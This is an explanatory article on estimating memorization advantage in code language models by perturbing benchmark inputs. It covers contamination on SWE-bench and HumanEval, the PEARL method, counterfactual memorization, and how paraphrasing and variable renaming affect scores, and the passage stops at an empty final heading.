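# Measuring memorization advantage in code language models with perturbed inputs

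## Why unknown training data makes coding scores hard to read

Memorization advantage is the gap between how well a language model handles material it has probably trained on and how well it handles similar material it has not seen. The gap matters for code models, which are large language models trained or adapted to read and write code, because many of the problems used to test them have been on the public web for years. A model may do well on a problem it trained on for reasons that will not help it solve new ones. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) estimated the gap for eight code models from the models' answers alone, without full knowledge of any model's training data.

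Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a bug in how it checked new usernames. The pattern it used ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches just before a final line break as well as at the very end, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The bug report and the fix are both public, and together they form one item of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes that OpenAI released in August 2024 to test coding models. A model that gets this item right may know how Python's patterns work, or it may have seen this fix in training. Its answer passes either way, and nobody outside the company that built the model can look up which it was.

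OpenAI was such an outsider when it examined its rivals' models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5, an OpenAI model, questioned three other models about every item, for up to fifteen turns each. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away. Given only the identifier of the username bug, Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the bug report word for word, and the repair down to the line numbers. Knowing Python isn't enough to produce the line numbers, so the model had very likely trained on the item. But the models recited only some items, and reciting an item doesn't show that a model needed its memory to pass.

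The answer has financial consequences. AI labs promote new models with coding scores, and companies use the same scores to choose their tools, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

### Exposure, memorization and the score

People who complain that a model "has seen the test" are conflating three questions: whether the item was in the training data, whether the model retained it, and whether retaining it raised the score.

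Exposure means that an item, or a close copy of it, was in a model's training data. When the item belongs to a benchmark later used to test the model, exposure is usually called contamination, though many papers call it "data leakage". Memorization means that the model has retained a particular training item, as opposed to patterns that carry over to new items. Usage varies, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination.

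The username bug shows how these questions can have different answers. Suppose the repair occurred once in the training data, in a copy of Django's source code. Training on it shifted the model's parameters slightly, and hundreds of thousands of further steps on other text shifted them again. If no detectable trace of the repair remains at the end, the model was exposed to it but did not memorize it. Now suppose the model did retain the repair and can reproduce it. If it also learned Python's patterns well enough to write `\Z` without that memory, it passes either way, and the memory adds nothing to the score.

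By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 very probably passed another Django item because of what it remembered. The tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for and which a model would be unlikely to choose through skill alone. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. That memory seems to have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, so what counts as part of "the item" is less clear than the definition suggests.

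Researchers have also planted benchmark items in training data themselves. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews these experiments and reports that models do memorize such items and use them. However, the effect can fade with further training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks up to 144 times. For a model with 124 million parameters, the questions appeared during one stretch of training. After further training on clean text, about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the model did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times than on questions that had never appeared. With the larger OLMo-7B, four insertions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and a further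 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

Accuracy can miss a memory too faint to help the model answer correctly. Bordt and colleagues therefore also tracked the model's loss, a finer measure based on the probability the model gives to the text, and the difference between planted and unplanted questions shrank there too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same forgetting, except that the effect of 144 repetitions stayed statistically significant. That exception is relevant to code because programmers copy well-known problems and their solutions from one repository to another, and items with many copies are the most likely to be remembered.

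An earlier study, Magar and Schwartz's *Data Contamination* (2022), found that a model can remember test data without scoring much better on it. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test sentences. They first measured how much better the model filled in the right label for these planted sentences than for others. Then, after ordinary training on the labelling task, they measured how much better it did the task on the planted sentences. In one run, the gap was 15% for recall and under 1% for task performance. BERT is tiny by present standards and labelling sentences is very different from programming, so the result shows little more than that the two gaps can differ.

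For program code, the cleanest measurement of the gain comes from *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026). Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks in Python and the database language SQL. Each task offered four values, only one of which made the program work, and nothing in the task indicated which. Singh then trained two versions of each model on the answers to opposite halves of the tasks, so for each task one version had been exposed to the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. These gains are modest given that the training data repeated each answer 32 times, and the exposed version still chose wrongly on most tasks. Their size depends on Singh's settings and would not transfer to a commercial model. The gain was almost as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks, which is a problem for any method that relies on rewording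 to remove the advantage.

### How benchmarks grade an answer

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems and a way to grade the answers. HumanEval, one of the 19 benchmarks that Djiré and colleagues used, has 164 Python problems. Each includes the opening line of a function, a description of what the function should do, a correct implementation and several unit tests, which are short programs that call the function and check the result. SWE-bench Verified has larger problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives a whole code repository as it was before a bug was fixed, along with the text of the bug report. The model does not see the original fix or its tests, which are kept for grading.

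Running tests is the better way to grade code, since any program that behaves correctly should pass, but it depends on good tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 items of SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that appeared nowhere in the description. A capable model that has not seen the original fix fails such a test, while a model that remembers the fix passes, so the test rewards memorization. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

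The alternative is to measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. *Memorization or Interpolation?* (Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of the study of code models, graded completed text and code by normalized compression distance, which relies on the fact that two similar texts compressed together take up little more room than one of them alone. For summaries it used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. Measuring resemblance is useful when there is nothing to execute, as with an English summary. But two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so a model that works out its own solution can score poorly while one that recites the reference scores perfectly. This makes resemblance a flawed measure of coding skill, though it may be useful for detecting memorization.

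The benchmarks in the study of code models cover five tasks:

- In code generation, the model writes a program from a description in ordinary language.
- In test generation, it receives a program and writes tests that check whether the program works.
- In program repair, it receives a faulty program and returns a corrected one; Defects4J, for instance, supplies 854 bugs from real Java projects.
- In vulnerability detection, it looks for security flaws in a piece of code.
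- In code summarization, it describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does.

Only code generation starts from a request in ordinary English. The other tasks start from code, which is harder to alter without changing what it does.

### What an outsider can inspect

How well anyone can answer the three questions depends on what the developer discloses. The best way to establish exposure is to search the training corpus for the item, although Singh notes that searching for matching strings misses paraphrases and translations. Few outsiders have the corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI developers, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added indicators and rated some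 companies for the first time. Competition and fear of lawsuits encourage secrecy, and Djiré and colleagues add that detailed knowledge of the training data could help attackers.

When the training data is unknown, token probabilities are the next best evidence. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An auditor can use these to calculate how probable a given text is under the model, and texts from the training data tend to be more probable than others. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, call access to token probabilities gray-box access. However, predictable text is probable whether or not the model was trained on it. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncovering the Tells* that simple probability scores mix up memorization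 with predictability. Program code is predictable because it has stock phrases and fixed grammar.

Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude normally see only the generated text, not the training corpus or the model's probabilities. This is called black-box or outputs-only access. Repeated sampling can still give rough probabilities. Niu and colleagues asked open models for the next word 100 times and counted the answers, but asked commercial models only ten times to save money. Most outputs-only methods work differently. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), they usually combine a "hook" in the prompt, which steers the model towards the text in question, with a change to the text that should cause mistakes if the model is relying on memory.

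A method that uses only a model's outputs needs no cooperation from the developer and works the same way on closed commercial models and on models whose parameters anyone can download. All eight models in the study by Djiré and colleagues are open, so token probabilities were available, but ignoring them allows comparison with models for which they are not. An outputs-only method can also measure how well the model does the task, as a benchmark score does, so its findings bear more directly on the score than a judgment about whether the model saw the test data. However, the findings are ambiguous, because a model's answers can get worse for many reasons unrelated to memory.

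### From PEARL to code models

The method began in May 2025 as PEARL (PErturbation Analysis for Revealing Language model Memorization). Five researchers at the University of Luxembourg and University College London built it to decide whether a model had memorized a given item, and tested it mainly on ordinary text. The same five and Jordan Samhi then applied it to code models, and presented that study at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The later study aimed to compare whole benchmarks, and to compare models, rather than judge single items.

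The method changes an input in small steps, without changing the task or its correct answer, and measures how the model's performance falls. Under this approach, a sudden drop suggests memorization, while a gradual decline suggests that the model has learned a pattern. The eight code models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results can show how the method behaves but not how much the models of late 2026 memorize.

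## What memorization advantage means

Djiré and colleagues define memorization advantage for a single item, as the difference between two probabilities:

ma(M, x, y) = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

M is the model, and (x, y) is a pair from its training data, where x is an input and y the output that followed it. For the Django username bug, x would be the bug report together with the faulty code, and y the published fix. The altered input x′ resembles x but is new to the model, such as a reworded version of the same report. The term p(y | x) is the probability that the model generates exactly y from x, and p(y | x′) is the probability that it generates the same y from x′. (In the paper, p has a subscript θ for the model's parameters, which are the same in both terms.) The upright bars mean absolute value, which makes a negative difference positive. If a model writes the published fix with probability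 0.7 from the original report and 0.2 from the reworded one, its memorization advantage on this item is 0.5.

### The premises

The gap measures an effect of exposure only if x was in the training data, x′ was not, and the two inputs would be equally hard for a model trained on neither. Djiré and colleagues state explicitly that x is seen and x′ unseen, but they imply equal difficulty only by calling the inputs "similar".

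In the PEARL paper, which contains the same formula, Djiré and colleagues concede that using it requires information about the training data. To do without that information, they rely on sharp falls in performance. Under their perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, memorization leads to such falls, but anyone reading a score has to infer memorization from the fall. That inference fails if something else also causes sharp falls. In the study of code models, Djiré and colleagues name one such cause, which is that the model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered problem.

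The "unseen" requirement is hard to satisfy. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a text as unseen only if the training data holds no near-duplicate of it, because a model that trained on a near copy has trained on the content. By that standard, a variant may not count as unseen if it is close to an original that the model has seen. Short programming problems can also have semantic duplicates, which are texts that pose or solve the same task in different words or code. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model OLMo 3 for semantic duplicates of MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises that is among the 19 benchmarks in the study of code models, and found at least one for every problem in its test set.

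Equal difficulty matters because models correctly predict a good deal of text they weren't trained on. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and counted how often it continued them correctly for exactly ten tokens. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages outside it. Without that comparison, readers could easily have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization.

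Cooper and colleagues compare seen passages with other passages that match them in source, format and length. Memorization advantage compares an item with an altered copy of itself, which keeps the subject matter more constant, but the copy is more likely to count as seen. The copy should be both unseen and as hard as the original, and larger changes make the first more likely but the second less likely. How well paraphrases and renamed variables meet either requirement depends on how they are made.

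### From probability to the quality of answers

Taken literally, the formula would measure memorization of code poorly, because the probability of a whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly with length. Suppose a function has 200 tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.95 given the original input and 0.90 given the variant. The probability of the whole function is then about 0.000035 with the original and 0.0000000007 with the variant. The original makes the function nearly 50,000 times as probable, but the memorization advantage, which is the difference between the two probabilities, is only about 0.000035. Memorized text can have an even lower probability. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability of 10⁻²⁷ could be enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the passage, because comparable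 unseen text scored even lower.

Djiré and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring output quality where the formula has probability. They let the model answer, grade its answers, and average the grades. In symbols, the average they estimate is

Q(x) = the sum, over all possible answers a, of p(a | x) × q(a)

where q(a) is the grade of answer a. If q is 1 for the training output y and 0 for everything else, Q(x) is just p(y | x), and the original formula comes back. If q is 1 for every program that passes the tests, Q(x) is the chance that the model solves the problem. If q measures resemblance to a reference answer, Q(x) is the average resemblance.

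Using the test pass rate instead of the probability of the published fix changes what the gap measures. Suppose a model recites the published fix when given the original bug report, but writes a different, equally correct fix when the report is reworded. The probability of the published fix drops sharply, so the formula gives a large memorization advantage. The pass rate stays the same, so a measure based on tests gives none, even though the model has clearly memorized the fix.

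With either measure, taking the absolute value hides whether the score rose or fell. A model that scores 0.50 on the original and 0.80 on the variant has the same memorization advantage, 0.30, as one that scores 0.80 on the original and 0.50 on the variant. A paraphrase that is clearer than the original could produce such a rise, which would not be evidence of memorization. The sensitivity score that Djiré and colleagues use in practice avoids this problem because it is based on falls between neighbouring levels of perturbation.

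### Comparing benchmarks and comparing models

Djiré and colleagues extend the idea from single items to whole benchmarks and models in two versions, both of which compare entire sets of sensitivity scores.

In the benchmark version, they compare one model's scores across benchmarks. If its scores on some benchmarks differ significantly from its scores on the rest, they take this as a sign that the model may have trained on those benchmarks. In the model version, they compare one model's scores on a benchmark with other models' scores on the same benchmark. A significant difference suggests that this model has an advantage on the benchmark that the others lack. To judge significance, they use the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence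 as the number of comparisons grows.

Both versions are relative, so neither measures how much a model has memorized in absolute terms. If all eight models had memorized HumanEval equally well, none of them would stand out on it, and if one model had memorized all 19 benchmarks equally well, no benchmark would stand out for that model.

The benchmark version also has the problem that benchmarks differ in more than exposure. Rewording will affect results on competition problems and one-line exercises differently even if the model has seen neither. The model version avoids this problem because every model receives the same items and variants, but a weak model may fail on a paraphrase that a strong one handles easily. Still, the model version is closer to the definition, and a model that stands out on one benchmark but not on others of the same kind gives more reason to suspect memorization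 than one that scores high everywhere.

### Membership advantage in privacy research

The PEARL paper calls its formula "membership advantage", a term that already had a different meaning in privacy research. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defined it through a game. Someone trains a model on a training set drawn at random from a population of records, then tosses a coin. Depending on the result, an attacker receives either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population, and has to guess which it is.

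The attacker's membership advantage is the true-positive rate (the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies) minus the false-positive rate (the share of fresh records the attacker mistakes for training records). An attacker who answers "training record" for 70% of the training records and 40% of the fresh ones has an advantage of 0.30. Blind guessing gives an advantage of zero.

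This 0.30 measures how well an attacker detects exposure over many records, whereas a memorization advantage of 0.30 measures how much better a model performs on one input than on another. The two often rise together because an attacker can exploit a model's much better performance on its training data, and Yeom and colleagues prove such a link for several simple attacks. But they also built image classifiers that reveal their training records to an attacker who knows what to look for, with very little loss of accuracy and regardless of how well the classifier performs on new images. A model can therefore have a high membership advantage and hardly any gap in performance.

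### Training with and without the item

The most direct way to find out what exposure to an item did to a model is to train the model again without that item. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines memorization this way for image classifiers. Memorization is the probability that the model labels an image correctly when the image is in the training set, minus the probability that it does so when only that image is removed. Both probabilities are for the same image, so the comparison needs no variant and cannot be affected by differences in difficulty.

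Feldman and Zhang calculate that even rough estimates for every image in a collection of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. They used an approximation instead, training each model on a random 70% of the images so that every image was included for some models and left out for others. This still required training 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to text. They trained 400 language models on each of three text collections, with each model seeing a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared how accurately models trained with and without it predicted its tokens, and called the difference counterfactual memorization. Their models had about 112 million parameters, and it would be impractical to train a commercial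 code model 400 times to audit a benchmark.

Counterfactual memorization can be low for a text with many copies, which is common in code, because removing one copy makes little difference if the model still trains on the others. Among news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. A famous programming problem that appears in a thousand repositories could have a counterfactual memorization near zero even though the model can reproduce the solution. Measuring how much contamination raised a benchmark score therefore requires removing every copy of the benchmark items from the training data.

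### A worked example

Suppose a model that was trained on a programming problem scores 0.80 on the original wording and 0.50 on a variant. An otherwise identical model that was not trained on the problem scores 0.60 and 0.45.

| | Original | Variant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the problem | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model never shown the problem | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Effect of exposure | 0.20 | 0.05 | |

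An outsider can measure only the top row, which gives a gap of 0.30. Half of that gap, 0.15, would exist without any exposure, because the variant is harder. Exposure raised the score on the original by 0.20, which is the counterfactual memorization. It also raised the score on the variant by 0.05, because some of what the model retained was useful there too. Exposure therefore adds only 0.15 to the gap, since the gain on the variant cancels 0.05 of the gain on the original.

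Zhang and colleagues have a term for the effect that training on one text has on performance on another, counterfactual influence. With it, the observed gap comes apart as follows:

observed gap = difference in difficulty + counterfactual memorization − influence on the variant

0.30 = 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.05

The gap therefore equals the counterfactual memorization if the variant is as hard as the original and exposure to the original does not change the score on the variant. Otherwise, they are equal only if the errors from the difference in difficulty and the effect of exposure happen to cancel.

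The same scores in the top row could have different causes. If the model that never saw the problem had also scored 0.80 and 0.50, exposure would have had no effect and the whole gap would come from a difference in difficulty. Exposure can also help without producing a gap, as when it raises a model's score from 0.60 to 0.80 on both the original and the variant. Singh's planted tasks came close to this case, since paraphrasing them left most of the gain in place.

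Carry-over of this kind can be large. Spiesberger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B further on exact copies of a random half of MBPP, together with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on that half and by 9 points on the half left out of training. If both halves started at the same accuracy, comparing them after training would show a gap of 8 points, less than half of the 17-point gain on the trained half.

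When semantic duplicates replaced exact copies, the gain was 2 points on the problems that had duplicates and 7 points on the others. Taking an absolute value would make this difference look like a 5-point advantage for the problems with duplicates. These figures compare different problems from one benchmark, whereas memorization advantage compares two wordings of one problem, so they show that carry-over happens in code but don't establish its size for variants.

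Carry-over between question formats can also be negative. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained *Hubble*, a set of models for research on memorization, in pairs, with one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with test questions inserted up to 256 times. One test was WinoGrande, in which a model picks the word that completes a sentence. They inserted some of its questions in multiple-choice form, then tested the model on the same questions as sentences with a blank. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

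If exposure in the worked example had lowered the variant's score from 0.45 to 0.40, the observed gap would be 0.40. Subtracting 0.15 for difficulty would leave 0.25, which still overstates the true effect of 0.20. An outsider who sees only the top row cannot tell whether the gap is too large or too small.

Research on correcting contaminated scores uses the "Original" column directly. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tests correction methods on the Hubble pairs and treats the accuracy of the model trained without the inserted questions as the true score. In the worked example, the true score would be 0.60 and the inflation 0.20, and neither number can be calculated from a gap of 0.30.

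### The comparison applied to code

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) makes the with-and-without comparison for code with less compute by using two checkpoints, which are saved states of one model from different points in its training. The model, OLMo-3-32B, went through a long pretraining stage and then a shorter stage, called midtraining, on a collection named Dolmino. The pretrained checkpoint served as the model without the code in Dolmino, and the midtrained checkpoint as the model with it.

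The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go from Dolmino. A language model selected those with logic that an owner might want to keep private, such as hard-coded business rules, which left 5,000 functions in most of the sets. Both checkpoints received the first line of each function and some of the code before it, but no description of what the function does, and wrote the rest.

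Meeus and colleagues then compared each result with the original function in two ways:

- For the text, they used BLEU, a score for how many short runs of tokens two texts share. A BLEU score of 0.75 or more counted as a near-verbatim copy.
- For the behaviour, a coding agent ran both functions on about ten inputs and compared what they returned, changed or printed. Agreement on at least 80% of the inputs counted as functional equivalence.

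A function counted as memorized only if the midtrained checkpoint reached the threshold and the pretrained one did not. For functional memorization, the BLEU score also had to stay below 0.75, which limited this category to cases that a search for copied text would miss.

On CraneCode, a set of rewritten Python code, the midtrained checkpoint produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6% of the functions, but the pretrained checkpoint already did so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions met the full condition, so an audit of the midtrained checkpoint alone would have reported about three times as much memorization.

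Functional memorization was more common than near-verbatim copying. OLMo-3-32B had functionally memorized between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the set, while near-verbatim rates across the study were 0.3% to 1.0%. Comparing texts missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. One of them contained fixed values for particular cities. The midtrained checkpoint's version of it was structured differently and had a BLEU score of only 0.26, but it gave the right results on 80% of the inputs. The pretrained checkpoint's version got none right.

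These percentages isolate memorization less cleanly than a true retraining would. Midtraining also included much other material, which may have improved the model's programming ability, so some of the apparent memorization could be skill. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and chose functions with arbitrary details partly to limit it. On the other hand, the pretrained checkpoint had already been trained on some of the code, and for that code the comparison captures only what further exposure added.

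In the worked example, Meeus and colleagues would compare the two entries in the "Original" column, and Djiré and colleagues would compare the two in the top row. The column comparison measures the effect of exposure more directly, but it requires a checkpoint from before the exposure, which developers of closed models do not release, whereas the row comparison requires only the finished model.

The functional results also suggest a kind of memory that the row could miss. Python functions whose behaviour the midtrained checkpoint reproduced in new code had, on average, 83 semantic near-duplicates in Dolmino's Python code, compared with about 14 for functions that it reproduced in neither way. In such cases the model seems to have retained logic that it saw in many forms, and it is debatable whether that counts as memorizing an item at all. Renaming a few variables would probably not disturb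 this kind of memory much, so a model could owe its success on a benchmark item to its training data and still get a low sensitivity score.

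## How the inputs are changed

The definition of memorization advantage requires a variant x′ but does not specify how to make one. In their study of code models, Djiré and colleagues paraphrase the written description for code generation and rename the variables in the code for the other four tasks. They make five variants of each item, ordered by how much they differ from the original input, which counts as level 0.

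### Paraphrases, renamed variables and flipped bits

The paraphrases come from BART, a language model from 2019. BART writes five versions of each description, and Djiré and colleagues sort them by cosine distance from the original. To measure this distance, an embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b,

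cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The closest paraphrase becomes level 1 and the most distant becomes level 5.

Sorting the paraphrases does not space them evenly. If they lie at distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.20, the last step is fifteen times as large as the one before it. Since the sensitivity score is the largest fall between neighbouring levels, one large change in wording can raise it even when there is no memorization.

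For code, Djiré and colleagues replace variable names with randomly generated ones and rename more variables at each level. The function below is a small program repair task with five variables. It adds up prices, is supposed to subtract a discount, and adds shipping. Suppose each level renames one more variable.

```python
# Level 0: original names
def total_price(prices, discount, shipping):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
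    reduced = subtotal * discount
    return reduced + shipping

# Level 2: two variables renamed
def total_price(qzv, discount, shipping):
    xpd = sum(qzv)
    reduced = xpd * discount
    return reduced + shipping

# Level 5: all five variables renamed
def total_price(qzv, hmt, wkb):
    xpd = sum(qzv)
    jrf = xpd * hmt
    return jrf + wkb
```

All three versions behave identically and have the same bug. With prices of 40 and 60, a discount of 0.2 and shipping of 5, they return 25 instead of 85, because the third line charges the discount rather than the discounted price. A programmer can still spot this at level 2, but at level 5 the code looks correct, because `hmt` could be a tax factor of 1.2.

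PEARL, the earlier method, uses the same procedure for text and code. A computer stores each character as a pattern of zeros and ones, called bits. PEARL flips some of these bits at random and turns the result back into text. For example, the letter "e" is 01100101, and flipping its last bit gives "d". In the PEARL paper, Djiré and colleagues describe the strength of the change both as the number of flipped bits and as the percentage of modified tokens, from 0 to 5.

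A flipped bit in code can change what the program does, whereas in ordinary prose it looks like a typing error. For example, `<` and `>` differ by a single bit, as do `+` and `/`. Consistent renaming avoids this problem, so it is a clear improvement on bit flips for the tasks that start from code.

### When a change counts as small

The perturbation sensitivity hypothesis is about small perturbations, which Djiré and colleagues define as ones that "would not change a human's response to the perturbed query". They add that people should ignore the perturbation or fail to notice it.

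Bit flips meet this standard in most prose, where readers notice the garbled letter and ignore it, but not in code whenever they alter an operator or a number. A paraphrase meets it if it asks for the same program, because a person who sees only the paraphrase wouldn't notice a change.

Renaming is harder to judge. Anyone would notice a name like `qzv`, but whether they could ignore it depends on the task. Someone can work out what `total_price` returns for given inputs without the original names, but needs them to repair it. Research on human programmers is consistent with this. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that descriptive names can help people find defects faster and that misleading cues can give them a false first impression of a program. So by the study's own standard, random names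 are a small change for some tasks and a large one for others.

Using two procedures also makes it harder to compare tasks. If a model has higher sensitivity scores on program repair than on code generation, the cause may be the task, or renaming may affect the model more than paraphrasing does.

### Requirements that a paraphrase can lose

A single word in a programming problem can decide which programs are correct. Suppose a description asks for "the k largest numbers in ascending order" and a paraphrase asks for "the top k numbers in order". A program that returns the numbers from largest to smallest reasonably satisfies the paraphrase but fails the original problem's tests. A paraphrase might also replace "substring" with "subsequence", which sounds interchangeable but allows skipped characters. In such cases a model's score falls because the problem has changed, whether or not the model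 memorized the original.

Cosine distance is a poor safeguard against this because it measures how similar two texts are overall. Spiesberger and colleagues searched training data for equivalents of benchmark problems and found that only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (a distance below 0.2) were true equivalents. Those pairs were separate texts from a large corpus, so the share would probably be higher for deliberate paraphrases. Still, a paraphrase that drops "ascending" may well be closer to the original than one that keeps every requirement but changes the sentence structure.

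The alternative is to check the variants. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes much narrower changes to school mathematics problems, which renamed the characters or replaced "$5" with "5 dollars". The researchers still discarded every pair in which the change had introduced an ambiguity. Djiré and colleagues state that their paraphrases keep the core requirements, but report no such check.

Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) provide the nearest evidence of how much light rewording can lower a model's performance, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*. They took 750 problems that GPT-4o had solved from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and had GPT-4o replace one, two or three keywords in each with synonyms. GPT-4o then solved 93% of the problems with one new word, 90.9% with two and 90.7% with three. Most of the drop came with the first word. Under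 the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, such an early, sharp fall is associated with memorization, and Jo and colleagues also attribute the drop to memorization.

Part of that fall is probably an artefact. GPT-4o had one attempt at each original problem, and the experiment kept only the problems it got right. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so GPT-4o would have failed some of the unaltered problems on a second attempt. Some synonyms may also have changed the problem, although the results were similar for 25 problems where the researchers picked the synonyms by hand. The seven-point fall is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of changing one word.

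### Information that names carry

To test how much code models rely on names such as `total_price`, Shen and colleagues gave models the same programs under different naming schemes. One scheme replaced names with numbered placeholders such as `var0`. Another replaced them with misleading names taken from an unrelated program. They checked that nothing else in the code had changed.

The table below includes three of the tasks the models did. In matching, a model decided whether a description belonged to a piece of code. In summarization, it described the code in one sentence. In completion, it finished a HumanEval function from its first line and part of its body, without the written description of the problem.

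| Task and measure | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (% correct) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Summarization (ROUGE-L) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion (% passing tests) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

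Placeholders are the closest match to the random names Djiré and colleagues use, since both remove meaning without suggesting a wrong one. Placeholders lowered these two models' matching scores by five to nine points and their summarization scores by about a fifth. In completion the effect was small, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better. Misleading names hurt performance far more, but Djiré and colleagues don't use them.

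As a control, Shen and colleagues also asked models for the type of a variable (whole number, text and so on) in 317 cases where the surrounding code was enough to determine it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. So renaming makes a task harder mainly when the names contain part of the answer.

Names also differ in how much they contribute. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single name per program, the ROUGE-L score for summaries was lowest for function names (16.8), followed by parameters (18.5) and local variables (19.0). Function names appeared least often in the code, so frequency doesn't explain the order. The number of renamed variables is thus only a rough measure of how strong a perturbation is. In `total_price`, renaming `prices` removes almost no information, but the bug can no longer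 be found once `discount` and `reduced` are renamed. A model with no memory of the function would do well up to that level and then fail abruptly, which is the same pattern that is supposed to reveal memorization.

A defender of the method could reply that models lose accuracy after renaming because the names had helped them recall the code. Shen and colleagues warn that contamination may have affected their results. The best evidence for this reply comes from *When Names Disappear* (2025), in which Le, Pham and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output. Names are irrelevant to this task in principle, because they don't affect the output. Yet on 96 of the more complex solutions from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, replacing names with placeholders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.9% to 75.5% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 80.2% to 65.3%.

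To test for recall, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones. A model that still gives the published output has probably memorized it. Llama 4 Maverick did this for nine LiveCodeBench programs with their original names, five with names made of characters that look alike, such as long strings of ones, and three with misleading names. Le and colleagues conclude that names act as cues for retrieving memorized answers, an assumption Djiré and colleagues rely on.

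However, recall does not seem to explain the whole loss. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output for a LiveCodeBench program, but the look-alike names still lowered its accuracy from 99.3% to 91.8%. The test detects only memories strong enough to override the new input, so weaker ones may have contributed. It is also harder to keep track of several variables with nearly identical names, and strings of random letters probably have some of the same effect.

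Le and colleagues also found that the effect of renaming depends heavily on the kind of code. They had models summarize programs from LiveCodeBench and from ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names. Renaming lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 for whole classes in ClassEval, but only from 73.4 to 70.1 in LiveCodeBench. The median variable name is about two characters long in LiveCodeBench and about eight in ClassEval, so the LiveCodeBench names held little information to remove. Two benchmarks that a model has never seen could therefore get quite different sensitivity scores because their programmers name things differently.

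### Rewordings already in the training data

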